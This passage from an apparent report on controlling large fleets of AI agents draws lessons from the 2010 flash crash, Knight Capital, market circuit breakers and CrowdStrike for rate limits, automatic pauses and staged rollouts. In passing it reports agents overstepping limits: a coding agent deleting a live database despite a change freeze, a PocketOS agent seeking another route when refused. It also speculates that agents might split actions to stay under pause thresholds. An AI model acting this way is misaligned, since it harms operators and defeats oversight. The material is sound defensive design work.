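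Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. The researchers found a correlation and did not establish that similarity caused the higher marks. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

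A model from another company is therefore a reasonable choice of checker, but a different maker is weak evidence that its mistakes will be independent, since companies train on overlapping public data. Ghanem prefers checks that use no language model where they exist. In the shop, a program that flags any price more than 15 percent below yesterday's would have caught the missing tax whatever model the instances ran. For Lovable's applications, a program could open each new one without logging in and try to read a private record, which would catch both an inverted check and missing database rules. Such programs find only the kinds of error their programmers anticipated, and they don't test whether the rule they enforce is right.

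## What happened when automated trading went wrong in 2010 and 2012

Securities markets have long used simple programs like the one that would have flagged the shop's wrong prices. These programs halt trading when a price moves too far from recent ones. Two failures of automated trading show what such checks can and can't do. Investigators could reconstruct both failures in more detail than most agent incidents because exchanges record the time of every order and trade.

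### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

Share prices plunged briefly on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated. Their staff published a joint report that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints its summary.

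The report traces the crash to the E-Mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A buyer gains or loses as the index rises or falls, without owning any shares. The E-Mini trades on only one exchange, which CME Group runs.

Worries about European government debt had already pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5 percent by 2:30 p.m. New York time. The buy orders waiting in the E-Mini had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion. A seller fills the highest-priced orders first and then has to accept lower prices, so a sale pushes the price down further when fewer orders are waiting.

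At 2:32 on May 6, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The press widely identified the company as Waddell & Reed, though the regulators did not name it. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The company had made a sale at least this large within the previous year, using manual orders and programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts of that sale took more than five hours.

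For about nine minutes the market absorbed the selling. The buyers included ordinary investors and high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. Arbitrageurs also bought E-Mini contracts while selling the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. Their trades carried the selling pressure from the futures market into the share market.

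| Time (p.m.) | E-Mini futures | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 contracts and the price falls about 3 percent | SPY also falls about 3 percent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7 percent | Around 2:45, many firms' trading programs pause automatically |
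| 2:45:28 | CME's software pauses trading for five seconds | Trading continues |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then rises | Some shares keep falling |
| 2:47:54 | The price is rising | Accenture, a consulting company, trades at one cent |
| 2:51 | The sell program finishes | Many shares are still recovering |
| 3:00 | | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

CME's chairman, Duffy (2010), told the Senate that just before the pause, the E-Mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second, after several traders sold a total of only 1,100 contracts. Almost no buyers were left, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened from its normal quarter of a point to 6.5 points.

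A separate crisis occurred in the share market. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Prices fell in many shares at once, so many of these systems paused together. Staff then had to work out whether the data was wrong, how much their firms stood to lose and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms resumed trading at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely.

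Orders to sell at any price then met "stub quotes", prices such as one cent that firms post only to satisfy a rule requiring them to always quote a price. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in Accenture and two other shares, but according to CME Group, orders moved to other exchanges where there may have been fewer buyers.

### The feedback loop

The crash grew through a loop between the sell program, the high-frequency traders and the remaining buyers:

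1. The program sold a number of contracts proportional to the previous minute's volume.
2. High-frequency traders bought many of them. They typically hold at most three or four thousand contracts, and had reached about 3,300, so they began to sell.
3. With few other buyers, they sold largely to one another. Each time a contract changed hands, it added to the volume again, although no new investor had bought it.
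4. The program measured the higher volume and sold faster.
5. The falling price drove more buyers away, so each new sale lowered the price further.

A simple calculation shows how strong the loop can become. Suppose that other traders account for 20,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands k times before someone keeps it. If the program sells s contracts in one minute, it sells this many in the next:

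0.09 × (20,000 + k × s)

If every contract finds a lasting buyer at once (k = 1), the program settles at about 2,000 contracts a minute. At k = 5 it settles at about 3,300, and at k = 10 at 18,000. Above k = 11.1 (1 ÷ 0.09), the rate never settles, and the program sells more every minute until its order runs out. On May 6 it averaged about 2,700 a minute up to 2:45. Nobody has measured k for that day, and it would have varied from second to second. Still, the calculation shows why volume is a poor guide to how much a market can absorb. A rule that slowed the program when the price fell would have weakened the loop.

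### The dispute over the cause

CME Group (2010) objected to the emphasis on a single seller. It said the sale made up 1.3 percent of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 5 percent of the selling in the three and a half minutes before the low. It also said the seller sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly, but its figures fit the regulators' account. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery, about two and a half times as fast as before. The price both fell and rose while the program was selling, so its selling alone can't explain the fall.

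The program's share of volume is a weak defense, however, because high-frequency traders were inflating the volume. A program that sells 9 percent of the previous minute's volume will fall below 5 percent of the current minute's whenever volume grows by more than 80 percent a minute, even as it sells faster. Comparing the program with other investors, leaving out firms that only pass contracts along, is more informative. Between 2:32 and 2:45, some of these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while others bought about 50,000 net. The program's 35,000 contracts were more than 40 percent of the sales and exceeded the whole gap of about 30,000. Without the program, buying would have matched selling if everyone else had behaved the same, though they probably would not have.

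*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko and colleagues, *Journal of Finance*, 2017) uses records of individual E-Mini trades to study the part high-frequency traders played in the crash. It concludes that they did not cause it, because they traded on May 6 as they had on May 3 to 5, with small holdings and high volume. In a June 2010 survey, by contrast, more than 80 percent of US retail financial advisers mainly blamed the day's volatility on too much reliance on computers and high-frequency trading.

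The study's finding is compatible with the loop. A program that sells whenever it holds more than a few thousand contracts does little harm when there are plenty of buyers, but when there are few, the same rule adds to the selling. The traders' programs did not malfunction, so monitoring each one for unusual behavior might not have given any warning.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some traders doubted that high-frequency traders passing contracts back and forth explained the crash. In 2015, US authorities offered a further explanation when they charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader working from his parents' home in London, with spoofing. A spoofer places large orders and cancels them before anyone can accept, to mislead others about how much selling is coming. The authorities alleged that Sarao's orders on May 6 contributed to the imbalance in the E-Mini, and he pleaded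 guilty in 2016 to spoofing and fraud. His plea established that he had manipulated the market but not how much of the crash he caused, and the other conditions for a crash were present without him.

In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit", and later evidence supports him. For designing safeguards, the order of events matters more than who was to blame. CME's software halted trading for five seconds without identifying a cause, about five years before the spoofing charges. CME Group credits the pause with the recovery because it gave buyers time to enter orders. The timing fits, but one event can't show whether prices would have recovered without the pause.

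### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was a US brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how Knight lost more than $460 million through a fault in its software. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight's order router, a program called SMARS, split each customer order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, kept sending small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, which left Power Peg unable to stop once it had filled an order, and they did not retest it.

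In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program due to start on August 1. Engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. From July 27, they installed the new code on a few servers at a time, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. Installing in stages gave no protection because no orders would depend on the new code until the exchange's program started.

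At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal Knight system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When trading started, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders without stopping. While processing 212 customer orders, the router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning.

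While trying to find the fault, Knight's engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too. If orders were spread evenly, the faulty code went from handling one order in eight to handling all of them. Removing the latest change is a standard first response to a software failure, and it works when that change is the cause, but here the fault was in the old code underneath.

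#### A limit that stopped nothing

Knight's trades went into an account with a $2 million cap on its total positions. The cap could have contained the loss, but it was not connected to the router. Counting both purchases and short sales, the final positions totaled $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the cap. At the average pace of the 45 minutes, the account would have passed the cap in under a second, or in about eight seconds at a tenth of that pace.

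The screen that staff used to monitor positions did not show the caps, so they had to know them by heart. It sent no automatic alerts, and on busy days it lagged and gave inaccurate figures. The account also collected unmatched trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new positions had come from. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group elsewhere in the company.

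Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly kept using test data to generate prices on the Monday after a weekend disaster drill. The mistake cost almost $7.5 million. Knight changed the controls on that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders. OpenAI's repair of its package server in July 2026 was similarly narrow.

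Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under an SEC rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets (SEC, 2013). The trading losses had already brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013), and its parent company merged with another trading firm in July 2013.

### When people noticed, and what they could undo

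The two events had very different delays.

| | Flash crash | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|
| Harm began | 2:41 p.m., with the steep fall in the E-Mini | 9:30 a.m., when the market opened |
| First signal | 2:45:28, when CME's software detected the fall | 8:01, with the first email, and 9:30, when senior staff saw the positions |
| Stop | 2:45:28 for the E-Mini, about 3:00 for shares | About 10:15 |
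| Reversed afterwards | More than 20,000 share trades | Trades in a few stocks |

In the E-Mini, the time to detect was about four and a half minutes and the time to stop was practically zero, because the same automated system detected the fall and paused trading. Counting from 2:32, when the sell program began, would make the time to detect about 13 minutes, but the program was doing what its owner intended, and the market was absorbing its sales until 2:41. Nobody stopped the sell program, which finished its order at about 2:51, almost six minutes after the pause.

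At Knight, the first signal came 89 minutes before the first bad trade, and senior staff noticed the positions as soon as trading began. Nearly all of the 45 minutes therefore passed after staff had noticed the problem, and a faster monitor would have saved almost no time, as in OpenAI's chatbot incident. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff in such an incident, and that its engineers needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without it, they looked for the cause while the router kept making about 89,000 trades a minute on average.

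#### Cancelling trades

Exchanges can cancel trades at obviously mistaken prices under "clearly erroneous" rules. After the close on May 6, the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel all share trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60 percent or more away from their 2:40 level (SEC, 2010). This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, many of them placed by small investors. At the time, share trades took three business days to settle, so in most cases the money and shares had not yet changed hands.

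The rule left out many people who had lost money. If a share was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it at $16 got it back, but one who sold at $17 did not and lost $23 a share compared with the 2:40 price. The exchanges chose the 60 percent threshold after the event, and many firms complained that the process wasn't transparent.

Cancelling trades also harmed some traders who had helped prices recover. Suppose a firm buys 1,000 of these shares at $10 and sells them at $30 as the price recovers, for a profit of $20,000. The purchase is 75 percent below the 2:40 price, so the exchange cancels it. The sale is only 25 percent below, so it stands. The firm now has to deliver 1,000 shares it doesn't own, and if it buys them at $40 it loses $10,000. According to the regulators, firms considered this risk during the crash when deciding whether to keep trading. Not knowing which trades would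 be cancelled gave buyers a reason to stay away when they were most needed.

Knight got much less relief. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the few stocks whose prices had moved furthest, under standards that regulators had tightened after the flash crash. In most of the 154 stocks, Knight had traded at prices close enough to normal for the trades to stand. The SEC counted only 37 stocks whose price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight made up more than half of the trading. Cancelling the other trades would have taken shares and money from people who had traded at ordinary prices and done nothing wrong.

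Knight therefore had to undo its mistake by selling what it had bought and buying back what it had sold. These compensating trades cost about 7 percent of the $6.65 billion. They couldn't correct the gains and losses of other investors who had traded at prices distorted by Knight's orders.

### Crashes too short for anyone to react

Some price movements end before a person could notice them. Neil Johnson and colleagues searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for such movements in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012 preprint, published in 2013). They counted a crash when, within 1.5 seconds, a price dropped at least ten times in a row without rising and lost more than 0.8 percent in total. They defined spikes the same way for rising prices. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day.

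Johnson and colleagues compared how long these events lasted with human reaction times. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to see that she is in checkmate. The researchers found that crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950 milliseconds were especially common. They interpreted this as an abrupt change from a market shared by people and machines to one with machines alone.

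An event that ends in half a second is too quick for a person to interrupt, whatever caused it, but its duration doesn't show what started it. A person who places one very large order can make a price collapse in milliseconds, because the exchange's computers fill the order that fast. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025), a study of such events in 2007, 2008, 2014 and 2021, notes that the behavior of human traders may be a different mechanism behind them. It compares how the events and the recoveries after them changed as trading became almost entirely automatic, and deliberately avoids a theoretical model, so it doesn't settle what caused them. Johnson and colleagues looked only at events under 1.5 seconds, so their method selected the ones that people could not have interrupted.

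The dispute over causes does not affect estimates of the total delay, L. If the harm is complete in 650 milliseconds, no one can respond in time to reduce it, so the person who trades at the bad price depends on limits that act beforehand or on reversal afterwards. Cancellation rarely helps in these cases, because a fall of 1 or 2 percent is too small to count as a clear error.

### What carries over to AI agents, and what does not

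The sell program treated trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more. AI agents can make the same mistake whenever they respond to a figure that other agents influence. Suppose one of the shop's agents orders stock in proportion to each product's page views, which it assumes come from customers, while twenty other instances open the same pages to check prices. The first agent orders more, the price agents check the larger listing more often, and the views rise again. Each agent follows its instructions, so an operator who inspected them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

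Safeguards can also cause harm when many of them react to the same event. In the share market, each firm that paused its programs protected itself, but because the firms all withdrew at once, sellers had no buyers. Similarly, if every instance of a customer-service agent hands its work to a person when an error rate crosses the same threshold, the staff may receive thousands of cases in one minute. Pausing an agent is safe only if the work can wait or someone else can take it over.

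Knight's failure could happen in almost the same way with AI agents, since it involved ordinary software, faulty installation and a response under pressure. An operator who sees agents making mistakes may be tempted to restore earlier instructions while the agents keep running, but if those instructions have their own fault, every instance will then have it. Halting the agents first loses some work, but it stops new errors while staff look for the cause.

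Markets nevertheless have several advantages that most operators of agents lack. An exchange can track much of what is happening through one number, the price, and compare it with the price a minute earlier. Mistakes by the shop's price agents are unusually easy to notice for the same reason. Operators can't tell from any single number that an agent has misread a contract, weakened an access check or deleted the wrong customer's file.

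Traders can also profit by correcting a price that is too low. When they buy, the price rises toward its normal level, which is how the E-Mini recovered. In the shop, each order at the wrong price adds to the loss, and a customer who reports the mistake gives up a bargain. In a database, an error usually stays until somebody finds it.

Exchanges also have the authority to cancel trades, because every member firm has agreed to their rules. Nobody has such authority over a sent email or an exported customer record. When a trader loses money, someone else usually has it, so cancelling the trade can return it. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, nobody has anything to return.

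In the 2010 flash crash, all E-Mini trading took place on one exchange, CME, so one program could stop it for everyone. Shares traded on many exchanges, and slowing a share on one of them sent its orders to the others. A company whose agents can reach its databases, mailboxes and suppliers by separate routes has the same problem as the share market. If every agent action passes through one system, the company can pause them all at once, as CME did, but it still has to decide which measurement should trigger the pause.

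## Setting speed limits, automatic pauses and staged starts

A company that sends every agent action through one system can use it to control how fast the agents act, when they pause and how many start at once. These controls reduce the number of wrong actions that take effect before someone notices and stops them, but they don't make the agents more accurate.

### Speed limits

A speed limit, or rate limit, caps the number of actions in a given time. In one common design, the system holds a store of permits. Each action uses one permit, and the system adds new ones at a steady rate until the store is full. With room for 500 permits and 14 new ones a minute, the agents can take at most 500 + 14 × 60 = 1,340 actions in an hour, including a burst of 500 at the start. A limit that counts actions in each clock hour is easier to build but allows larger bursts. With a limit of 1,000 an hour, agents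 can take 1,000 actions at 10:59 and another 1,000 at 11:00.

The system can queue actions over the limit or refuse them. Queuing preserves the work but lets it go out of date, so a price update that waits three hours may overwrite a newer price. If the system refuses an action, the agent may retry it repeatedly or look for another route, as the PocketOS agent did when its login details didn't match.

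#### One limit for all instances

A limit on each instance doesn't limit the total number of actions. If 1,000 instances are each allowed to make one update a minute and the company starts another 1,000, the number of updates doubles without any instance exceeding its limit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 25 actions each, so a cap of 100 actions per agent would not have stopped most of them.

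Securities law already requires a combined limit. The rule the SEC enforced in the Knight case, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset thresholds "in the aggregate for each customer and the broker or dealer". Where appropriate, brokers add finer limits, for example by type of security. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it.

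Immediate counting matters even more with many instances. If one permit is left, a thousand instances could each see it on the counter and act, so the system has to check the counter and take the permit in a single step. Alternatively, the operator can give each instance its own share of the total, which needs no shared counter but wastes the shares of idle instances.

The limit also has to be outside the agent's control. The SEC rule requires brokers to keep their financial limits under their "direct and exclusive control", and FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticizes firms that let a trading venue set their thresholds. A limit that exists only in an agent's instructions is weaker still. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a live database although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating test data from live data and adding a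 mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

A limit on the number of actions does not stop a single large one. PocketOS lost its database to one call, which a limit of one action a minute would have allowed. The EU regulation sets separate limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. An agent's operator could similarly cap the number of records one action may change and the amount of money it may move.

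Some limits reject an action outright (a hard block), while others show a warning that a person can dismiss (a soft block). In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. UK regulators found that the bank's hard blocks stopped $255 billion of it. The trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and the bank had sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. Share prices plunged briefly across Nordic markets. ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, has since issued a briefing on such controls because national supervisors applied them differently. The briefing covers both kinds of block and draws on a review that followed the 2022 crash, according to Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

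#### Working out the limit

Regulators leave the number itself to the firm. The SEC's staff say only that choosing a threshold takes "reasonable business judgment", as the legal news site Mondaq reports. For agents, the formula for irreversible errors can supply a starting point. If B is the number of irreversible wrong actions the operator is willing to accept in one incident, the highest rate for all instances together is:

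Actions per minute = B ÷ (p × (L − W))

In the billing example, a faulty instruction made 5 percent of updates wrong. The total delay, L, was 168 minutes, and the undo window, W, was 60 minutes. Suppose the company will accept 100 wrong invoices.

| Total delay (L) | Share of updates wrong (p) | Limit for all instances |
|---|---|---|
| 168 minutes | 5 percent | 18.5 a minute |
| 168 minutes | 100 percent | 0.9 a minute |
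| 84 minutes | 5 percent | 83 a minute |
| 84 minutes | 100 percent | 4.2 a minute |
| 60 minutes or less | Any | None needed to prevent irreversible errors |

L and p should be set for bad days, because the limit is meant for them. L should be the 95th percentile of measured delays, and p should be the error rate of the worst fault that all the instances could plausibly share. That rate may be close to 100 percent if one wrong instruction affects every action. Any burst the system allows counts against the total. If p is 5 percent, 100 wrong invoices correspond to 2,000 updates in 108 minutes, so a burst of 500 leaves just under 14 updates a minute.

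At a limit of 18.5 updates a minute, a day's work for the 1,000 instances would take 54 days. Detection would also be slower, because the 335 updates that a program needs to detect the rise in errors would take 18 minutes to arrive instead of 20 seconds. A company in this position does better to shorten L or hold the invoices for longer, and to keep a strict speed limit for actions that it can't reverse at all.

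Emails are such a case. With W at zero, the limit is B ÷ (p × L). If the shop will accept ten wrong emails and a shared fault could make every email wrong, its agents may send 13 an hour by day, when L is 45 minutes, and about one an hour at night, when L is eight hours. Agents that write 200 an hour would soon build up a queue. The shop could instead let them send only fixed texts, such as order confirmations, which are less likely to share a fault.

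### Automatic pauses

An automatic pause halts activity without a human decision when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. In financial markets, this is called a circuit breaker. A speed limit slows work even when nothing is wrong, whereas a pause has no effect until it triggers.

If a program can check each action, the error rate is the most direct measure. Otherwise the operator has to measure something that usually changes when agents go wrong, such as the number of refused actions, the number of changes that staff reverse or the money moved in an hour. Each of these misses some faults. When the shop's instances lowered every price by a sixth, they made no more updates than usual, so a pause triggered by the number of updates would not have worked, but one triggered by the average price change would have.

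The EU regulation requires firms to count how many times a trading strategy has run, and the system must switch itself off after a set number of repetitions. Almost any such limit would have stopped Knight's router early. A similar limit would catch an agent that keeps sending the same customer the same refund.

#### Where to set the threshold

A sensitive threshold causes false alarms. When there are many instances and a program checks every action, operators have little reason to fear that pauses will do more harm than the mistakes they prevent. In the billing example, a threshold that makes false pauses ten times rarer lets through only about three more wrong updates before a real alarm. Choosing a threshold is harder when errors show up late or the monitor checks only a sample.

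A threshold should be a rate or percentage rather than a fixed count. US exchanges learned this from the market-wide halts they introduced after the crash of October 1987. The halts originally depended on how many points the Dow Jones index had lost, and as share prices rose over the following years, the same point loss became a smaller percentage. On October 27, 1997, a fall of about 550 points closed the market early, though it was only about 7 percent. Arthur Levitt, then the SEC's chairman, thought the halt unnecessary. A fixed count of errors fails in the same way when an operator adds instances. If 100 instances each take one action a minute and get 1 percent wrong, they make 60 errors an hour, well below a threshold of 200 an hour. With 1,000 instances, normal work would cross that threshold every 20 minutes.

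The current US rule has three levels, based on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from its previous close. A fall of 7 percent stops trading for at least 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent stops it for at least another 15, and a fall of 20 percent ends the day's trading. Each of the 15-minute halts can happen only once a day. An operator of agents could copy this graded response, for example by pausing the agents briefly when one check fails, running a second check, and stopping them completely if that fails too.

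The 7 percent level triggered on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index did not fall 13 percent on any of those days. The halts may have calmed the market, but we can't observe the same days without them.

#### The halts of August 24, 2015

Pauses in single securities have a more troubling record. After the flash crash of 2010, US exchanges adopted a rule that keeps each security's price within a band around its recent average. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes.

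The rule's hardest test came on Monday, August 24, 2015. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, had fallen more than 5 percent before the market opened, and the E-Mini had reached the lowest price its exchange allowed. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that the New York Stock Exchange's own safeguards kept nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds (ETFs, funds that people buy and sell like shares) from starting to trade on time, which left traders little basis for pricing the funds. There were 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, while four-fifths of such products had none.

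The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) counted pauses in 462 ETFs. Ninety of them paused, and only 16 of the 90 did so just once. Fifty paused more than four times, and one paused 11 times. (The SEC's cover memo wrongly describes the 90 as the funds without pauses, but the attached analysis shows the opposite.)

One fund, which holds less volatile S&P 500 shares, paused five times between 9:30 and 9:55. After each of the first three pauses, it traded for exactly 15 seconds, the shortest interval the rule allows, before pausing again. It traded for less than two minutes in the first half hour. The pauses gave everyone time to think, but the conditions that had moved the price were still there when each one ended.

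It is less clear whether the pauses made things worse. A large iShares fund that tracks the S&P 500 paused twice, and between the pauses the difference between its best buying and selling prices widened to more than 250 times the average. For SPY and a Vanguard fund that track the same index, the difference was about six times as wide as usual. But the iShares fund was already in trouble before its first pause. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy trace the pauses to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of firms willing to buy and sell, which suggests that the pauses were at least partly a symptom of the trouble. The SEC's contractor called its work exploratory and did not test what would have happened with fewer pauses.

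Exchanges reopened paused securities by different procedures, which added to the confusion. ICI, the fund industry's trade body, complained and asked the exchanges to agree on a single procedure.

Agents can also depend on one another, as the funds depended on their shares. If the billing instances pause halfway through a batch while another group keeps sending invoices, customers receive bills based on half-updated accounts. The pause should therefore cover every group that uses the paused group's results.

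#### Rushing to act before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5 percent, trading halted for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move ended trading for the day. The index reached the 7 percent limit on January 4 and again on January 7, when trading ended less than half an hour after it began. The authorities suspended the rule from January 8.

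The two levels were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, prices were close to a second that would stop investors from selling until the next day, so anyone who wanted to sell had a reason to do so immediately. Economists call this the magnet effect, and China's securities regulator cited it when it dropped the rule. *Trading strategies during circuit breakers and extreme market movements* (Goldstein and Kavajecz, 2004) describes the same acceleration in trading in New York as prices neared the halt of October 1997.

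Halting a single share can also make trading in it heavier and more volatile afterwards. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Lee, Ready and Seguin compared halts with periods when prices moved as far but trading continued. On the first full day after a halt, trading volume was 230 percent higher than after the comparison periods, and prices were 50 to 115 percent more volatile. However, officials may have halted the shares with the most unsettling news, and matching on price moves can't fully correct for that.

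These objections apply only partly to agents. Traders rush because a halt would cost them money, but an agent that updates prices has no money at stake. An agent told to finish a task might still show a milder form of this behavior, hurrying or splitting one large action into several small ones if it can see how close the threshold is. This is a guess, because the market studies concern people and firms. Hiding the counter from the agents would help and has little downside. It also helps to space the levels widely and keep the first one well above normal variation.

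#### Who may restart

Market-wide halts end on a timer, which can work because the problem is often a temporary shortage of buyers, but a faulty instruction will still be faulty after 15 minutes. The EU's rule on repeated executions is a better model for agents because it keeps the trading system off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. Under the same regulation, a firm can send an order blocked by its limits only for a specific trade, in exceptional circumstances, after the risk department has checked it and a designated person has approved it.

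The person who restarts agents should know what caused the pause and should not be the one whose work is waiting. After the July 5 shutdown, OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations with the cause only partly fixed. A designated person also has to be reachable. If nobody is on duty overnight, one false pause at midnight stops the shop's agents for eight hours, and the shop should count those hours as a drawback of the pause.

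The EU also requires a manual counterpart, a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. It cannot reverse completed trades. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order. According to ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), the rule covers every trading venue. Like the kill function, a pause for AI agents has to cancel queued actions, and it also has to stop new ones.

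### Staged starts

In a staged start, which engineers call canarying, a few instances act first, and the operator adds more only when their results look sound. If ten of the billing company's 1,000 instances had received the faulty instruction first, the same 168-minute delay would have left 84 wrong updates instead of 8,400, and 54 irreversible ones instead of 5,400.

#### How many clean actions are enough

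Suppose an instance makes a serious error, such as billing the wrong customer, with probability p on each action. The chance that n independent actions contain no such error is (1 − p)^n, which falls below 5 percent when n reaches about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After 300 actions without a serious error, the operator can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000 such actions. If one error occurs along the way, the number of actions needed rises to about 4.7/p.

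The operator can choose n, the number of clean test actions to require, from the number of irreversible errors it will accept at full scale. At 1,000 updates a minute, the 108 minutes beyond the undo window contain 108,000 updates. Keeping irreversible errors below 100 therefore requires an error rate, p, below 100 ÷ 108,000, or 0.09 percent. That takes about 3,240 clean actions, which ten instances complete in 5.4 hours. This delays the work far less than the permanent speed limit that would otherwise be needed, but it protects only against faults that are present and visible during the test.

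Waiting for a clean run makes no sense for ordinary errors, because agents that normally get 1 percent of updates wrong have only a 5 percent chance of getting 300 right in a row. The operator instead compares the first group's error rate with the usual one. Detecting a rise to 5 percent takes 335 updates, which ten instances complete in 34 minutes.

An action counts as clean only when an error in it would have had time to show. If the company learns about billing errors from customers, who write the next day, a first group that looks clean after 5.4 hours is almost no evidence that the actions were correct. The wait must last at least as long as detection takes, starting from the last action that counts toward n. When agents work on long tasks, the first group should finish whole tasks, since errors can stay hidden for most of a run.

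#### Why a small group reveals shared errors

A fault in the instructions, the model or a shared tool is present in every instance, so 300 updates by a first group of ten are as likely to reveal it as any other 300 updates. A fault in a single instance, such as a damaged file that only it reads, has a 1 percent chance of being in a first group of ten out of 1,000. Missing it is acceptable in a staged start, because that instance can do only a thousandth of the work.

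The first group of agents needs to handle the same kinds of cases as the rest. Operators like to begin with easy customers, who may never trigger a fault that all the agents share. Some faults appear only when many agents run at once, because they come from the agents' combined activity. Ten price agents do not overload a supplier's server or inflate another agent's count of page views. Increasing the group in steps, such as from 10 to 100 to 1,000, gives these effects a chance to appear while they are still small. Each step delays the full launch by another detection period.

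#### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a small configuration file that crashed the machines that loaded it. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate, an average of about 109,000 a minute. Airlines, hospitals and banks lost the use of their computers at the same time.

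CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent configuration files to all customers at once. Customers could choose to run an older version of the program for safety, but that choice did not apply to these files. One file made the program read a value that did not exist, which crashed almost every machine that loaded it, so a handful of test machines would have been enough to reveal the fault. If the company had sent the file to one machine in a thousand for the same 78 minutes, roughly 8,500 machines would have crashed.

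Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines. Many could not stay on long enough to fetch the corrected version, so staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online.

Changes to AI agents can similarly bypass an operator's staged rollout. The operator may test a new model carefully and then edit a shared instruction file that every instance reads within a minute. A supplier may also change a model or tool without notice, and the only protection against that is to use a fixed version.

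#### Google Cloud, June 2025

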